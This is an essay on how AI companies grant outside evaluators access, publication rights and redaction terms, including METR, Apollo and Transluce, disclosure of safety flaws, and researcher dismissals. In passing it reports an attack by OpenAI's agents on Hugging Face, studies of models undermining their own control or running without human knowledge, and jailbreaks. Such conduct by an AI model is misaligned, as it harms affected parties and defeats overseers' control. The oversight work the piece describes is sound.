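Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the one behind the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a software company, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company uses a model internally, long before customers get it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to warning signs, and evaluators can't test those by prompting a model. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees.

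Anthropic promised something like this in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on September 12 by promising "employee-like access". The two companies then set up quite different arrangements.

Anthropic announced its own arrangement for outside access on October 15. CNA reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

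Anthropic places outside evaluators in three tiers. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public. The third tier, which includes METR, has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts in the first tier and is currently checking what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

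Trusting a new partner gradually is reasonable, but it also gives the partner a reason to be agreeable. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic will decide afterwards whether to promote SecureBio to a more trusted status.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research also described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on what OpenAI may withhold from Apollo.

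| Assessor | Scope | Staff and duration | Exclusions | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff; no end date reported | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute them in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control | Six staff for four months | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; staff OpenAI hasn't approved | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Confidential material, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
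| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December | Any further access that OpenAI declines to give | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models | Trade secrets and other non-public information; Transluce may say if they affected its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No duration reported | Other training runs, in the first phase | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information |
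| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | No duration reported | None reported | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

OpenAI's agreements don't give assessors the access an employee has, and Transluce says so about its own agreement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. She says employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

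OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI also says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

How much the limits matter depends on the question. Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded a model for undermining its developers' control. For that, checkpoints and training data are probably more useful than Slack messages. But an assessor investigating whether OpenAI had skipped one of its own safety checks would need to read staff messages from the time. Zvi Mowshowitz observes on his blog, thezvi, that none of the four assessments is designed to find out whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices,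 though he welcomes them as a first step.

METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI and METR haven't settled the scope of a planned second assessment.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team launched a model internally before finishing a required test. If Apollo finds no record of this, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. The more damaging a statement is, the less reason OpenAI has to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions,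 so a careful reader could learn something from a long list of refusals.

The rule also protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer can be mistaken. But it is harder to defend if employees can't approach Apollo freely. When an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Transluce will get access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about it, so the public won't see findings on the kind of model that Apollo's September argument was mostly about. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least act on it. Transluce will also publicly list what access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

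Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some variation makes sense, because someone who analyses a model's internals needs different things from someone who reviews a company's tests, but different terms make the reports hard to compare. Transluce plans to describe its conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, and comparison would be easier if the other three did the same.

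### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI had also made promises about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters then spoke to two people familiar with the negotiations. According to its report in The Indian Express, both companies had been seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. The companies were worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

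A ban on evaluators working for two companies at once is easier to justify than an observer. The ban wouldn't restrict how evaluators work at either company they chose, although it might be expensive because few people are qualified. An observer would learn which attacks the testers were trying during the blind phase and could discourage employees from talking openly.

Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators who had worked with it before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It acknowledged that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which matches the first of its three tiers. OpenAI said that it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

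OpenAI had recently kept more control than that. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of METR's post. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. So the evaluators had good reason to want the new promises in writing.

The companies had begun to state their own terms. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI also said assessors should control their findings while the company protects sensitive information.

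Evaluators published their minimum conditions the same month in an open letter that more than 200 researchers signed, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. On October 14, METR added proposals for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also wants evaluators of unreleased models to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same question.

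Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public about the limits on their work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI conceded less on two other demands, private interviews and broad access. Disclosing the limits lets an assessor warn readers that a question remains open, but doesn't help answer it.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Much of the argument is about the word "confidential", which can cover a flaw that attackers could still use, a trade secret, or a fact that would merely embarrass the company. Publishing an unrepaired flaw can harm the public, so testers should keep it quiet until the owner has had time to repair it. Publishing a trade secret mainly helps competitors, and this reason for secrecy may last for years. Embarrassment isn't a good reason to withhold anything from a report meant to inform the public.

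A single finding can be all of these. Suppose testers discover that the chatbot's classifier never checks files the chatbot creates, although the company has told customers that the classifier checks everything. An attacker could use this today. A full explanation might reveal how the company built its safeguards, and would show customers that the company had misinformed them. Customers most need to know that the company's statement was false and when it fixed the problem. The testers could report both after the repair and never publish how the safeguards work.

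Other cases are harder because a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For example, a rival might like to know whether a model reasons in words that people can read, but that design choice also affects how well anyone can supervise the model. A source told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. Anthropic has avoided some of these arguments by withholding its model architecture from METR entirely, so METR can't judge risks that only the architecture would reveal.

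If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it can use the label to hide embarrassing information. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo or redact Apollo's findings just because they are unfavourable, but OpenAI itself gives the reason for any redaction it wants. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will have the unredacted report, so it can compare the two versions. It is meant to be independent, although it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. An arbitrator with no connection to either side would be more convincing.

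### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Coordinated disclosure is an established way to handle unrepaired flaws in computer security. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the owner, waits while the owner repairs it, and then publishes. OpenAI says in its policy on assigning public identifiers to flaws that it aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It asks people who report flaws not to share the details while it works on a fix, and promises to keep their reports confidential.

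Without a deadline, an owner could keep a flaw secret by never finishing the repair. Software researchers therefore often set one, commonly 90 days. OpenAI, which also finds flaws in other organisations' software, commits to no strict timeline for disclosing them. It may publish if the vendor agrees or if there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. In some circumstances it may inform government bodies such as CISA without the vendor's consent. OpenAI evidently thinks that a finder shouldn't always have to wait for permission, and people who find flaws in its own products could fairly ask for the same freedom.

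The usual procedure needs some changes for AI safeguards. A retrained classifier may still miss attacks similar to the reported one, and a published description could help someone find them. The tester and the system owner could agree beforehand that a repair is finished when the original attack and, say, 20 variations of it all fail on the live system. They would still need a publication deadline, because repairs to some weaknesses might never pass that test.

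How long to wait before publishing also depends on the repair. OpenAI fixed the session takeover in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so CAISI had little reason to wait long before describing it. The jailbreak that led Anthropic to rebuild its safeguard architecture presumably took much longer to fix. If a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, one developer's repair doesn't protect the others, so the finder should warn all of them before publishing.

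Researchers who have no agreement with the owner can report flaws too. OpenAI invites reports from "hackers acting in good faith" and pays rewards through a bug bounty programme. In a 2024 version of the programme's rules, OpenAI promised safe harbour, meaning protection for people whose research follows the rules, and kept the final decision on each reward. Bug bounties usually cover software faults such as leaked data and exclude many failures of a model's behaviour. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI has since opened a separate public channel for misuse and safety problems.

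Unofficial testers don't get the scores, design documents or exemption from account bans that an official tester might get. The company may close their account and end a promising search for a jailbreak. Safe harbour protects only those who follow the rules, so anyone unsure whether an experiment breaks them takes a legal risk by running it.

An independent researcher who hasn't signed an agreement with the system's owner doesn't have to send it a draft before publishing. If she finds that a chatbot flatters its users, she can publish immediately, because the finding contains no trade secret and gives attackers nothing to exploit. She will understand less about the cause than an embedded evaluator would, but the owner can't suppress the finding by ending her access, since any customer can repeat her experiment.

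### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to explain things to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over contact with outsiders. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that examined the attack.

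OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a statement that refers to an internal investigation and says they acted "outside established company procedures". People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI later said that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

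The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes an open letter of October 8 in which the three say that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that used to be normal. OpenAI answered the next day that there had been a "significant breach of trust". It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include continued work with outside researchers.

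The public statements don't settle who is right. OpenAI is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons. But the three were among the employees who worked most closely with outside researchers, and their colleagues can't easily tell which conversations broke the rules.

An engineer in that position may decide to keep quiet. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. In a similar case, an employee who knew where the missing records were could save outsiders days of work, but only if she felt safe mentioning them. An access agreement could help by listing what staff may tell evaluators without asking first, and by barring the company from punishing anyone who keeps to the list.

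All three also criticised the November agreements. Balesni recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, since Altman had already promised employee-like access. Korbak called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. All three critics have an obvious grievance against the company, but Transluce's description of its own access supports them on this point.

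### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators can lose their independence through money as well as contracts. METR tries to prevent this by accepting no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

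Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is in a more awkward position because it belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. The newsletter Newsroom Test lists Accenture among the six largest consulting firms in Anthropic's partner network, which ranks members partly by how many customers they have helped start using Claude. The trade site Channel Dive reports that partners also earn referral credits for bringing in new business. Accenture therefore benefits commercially when companies adopt Claude, and a harsh report from Faculty could make those companies hesitate.

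None of this shows that Accenture has influenced Faculty's work, which was still at an early stage in October. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence is critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Readers could more easily trust Faculty if it disclosed in its reports what Accenture earns from selling Claude, and if Accenture's sales staff had no part in the evaluation.

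Some conflicts of interest don't involve a fee. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour, and may now have to judge how well some of the same methods work. That experience helps Apollo know where to look, but may also make it reluctant to find fault with work it contributed to. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

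An evaluator who takes no money still needs access, and the company can refuse to renew it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so. Companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. The fee would then no longer be a source of pressure, and each company would have less control over who evaluates it, but it could still refuse access unless a law or contract required it.

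### What evaluators leave out

METR has been unusually open about how its need for access affects its writing. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements.

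Until it approved the use of its private information, any company could leave the project without METR telling the public. Such departures could distort a report. If ten companies joined, three had a serious problem, and two of those three left quietly, the report would show a problem at one company in eight (about 13%) instead of three in ten (30%). METR doesn't say that any company left. The option to leave also gave each company some bargaining power while it stayed.

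Companies could redact or anonymise their private information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

METR chose some of the omissions itself. It left out certain unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though such comparisons would have been especially useful to a customer choosing between two developers. METR connects these choices with its need for good relationships with the companies. A careful writer might have dropped the unflattering claims anyway, but METR presumably felt less pressure to drop a flattering claim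 that was equally weak.

The METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack shows similar pressure. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledge considering whether a harsh report might deter other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, which is a respectable reason for restraint.

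Evaluators with access can still be critical, and in at least one case a critical review didn't end that access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote that the report did not "adequately support its conclusion". METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey and said that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator in its programme.

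That review also shows a limit of counting redactions. METR notes in the updated version that Anthropic didn't ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic had published much of its evidence only in summary, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit the rest. A company that publishes summaries from the start has little to redact, so readers also need to know what evidence the report omits.
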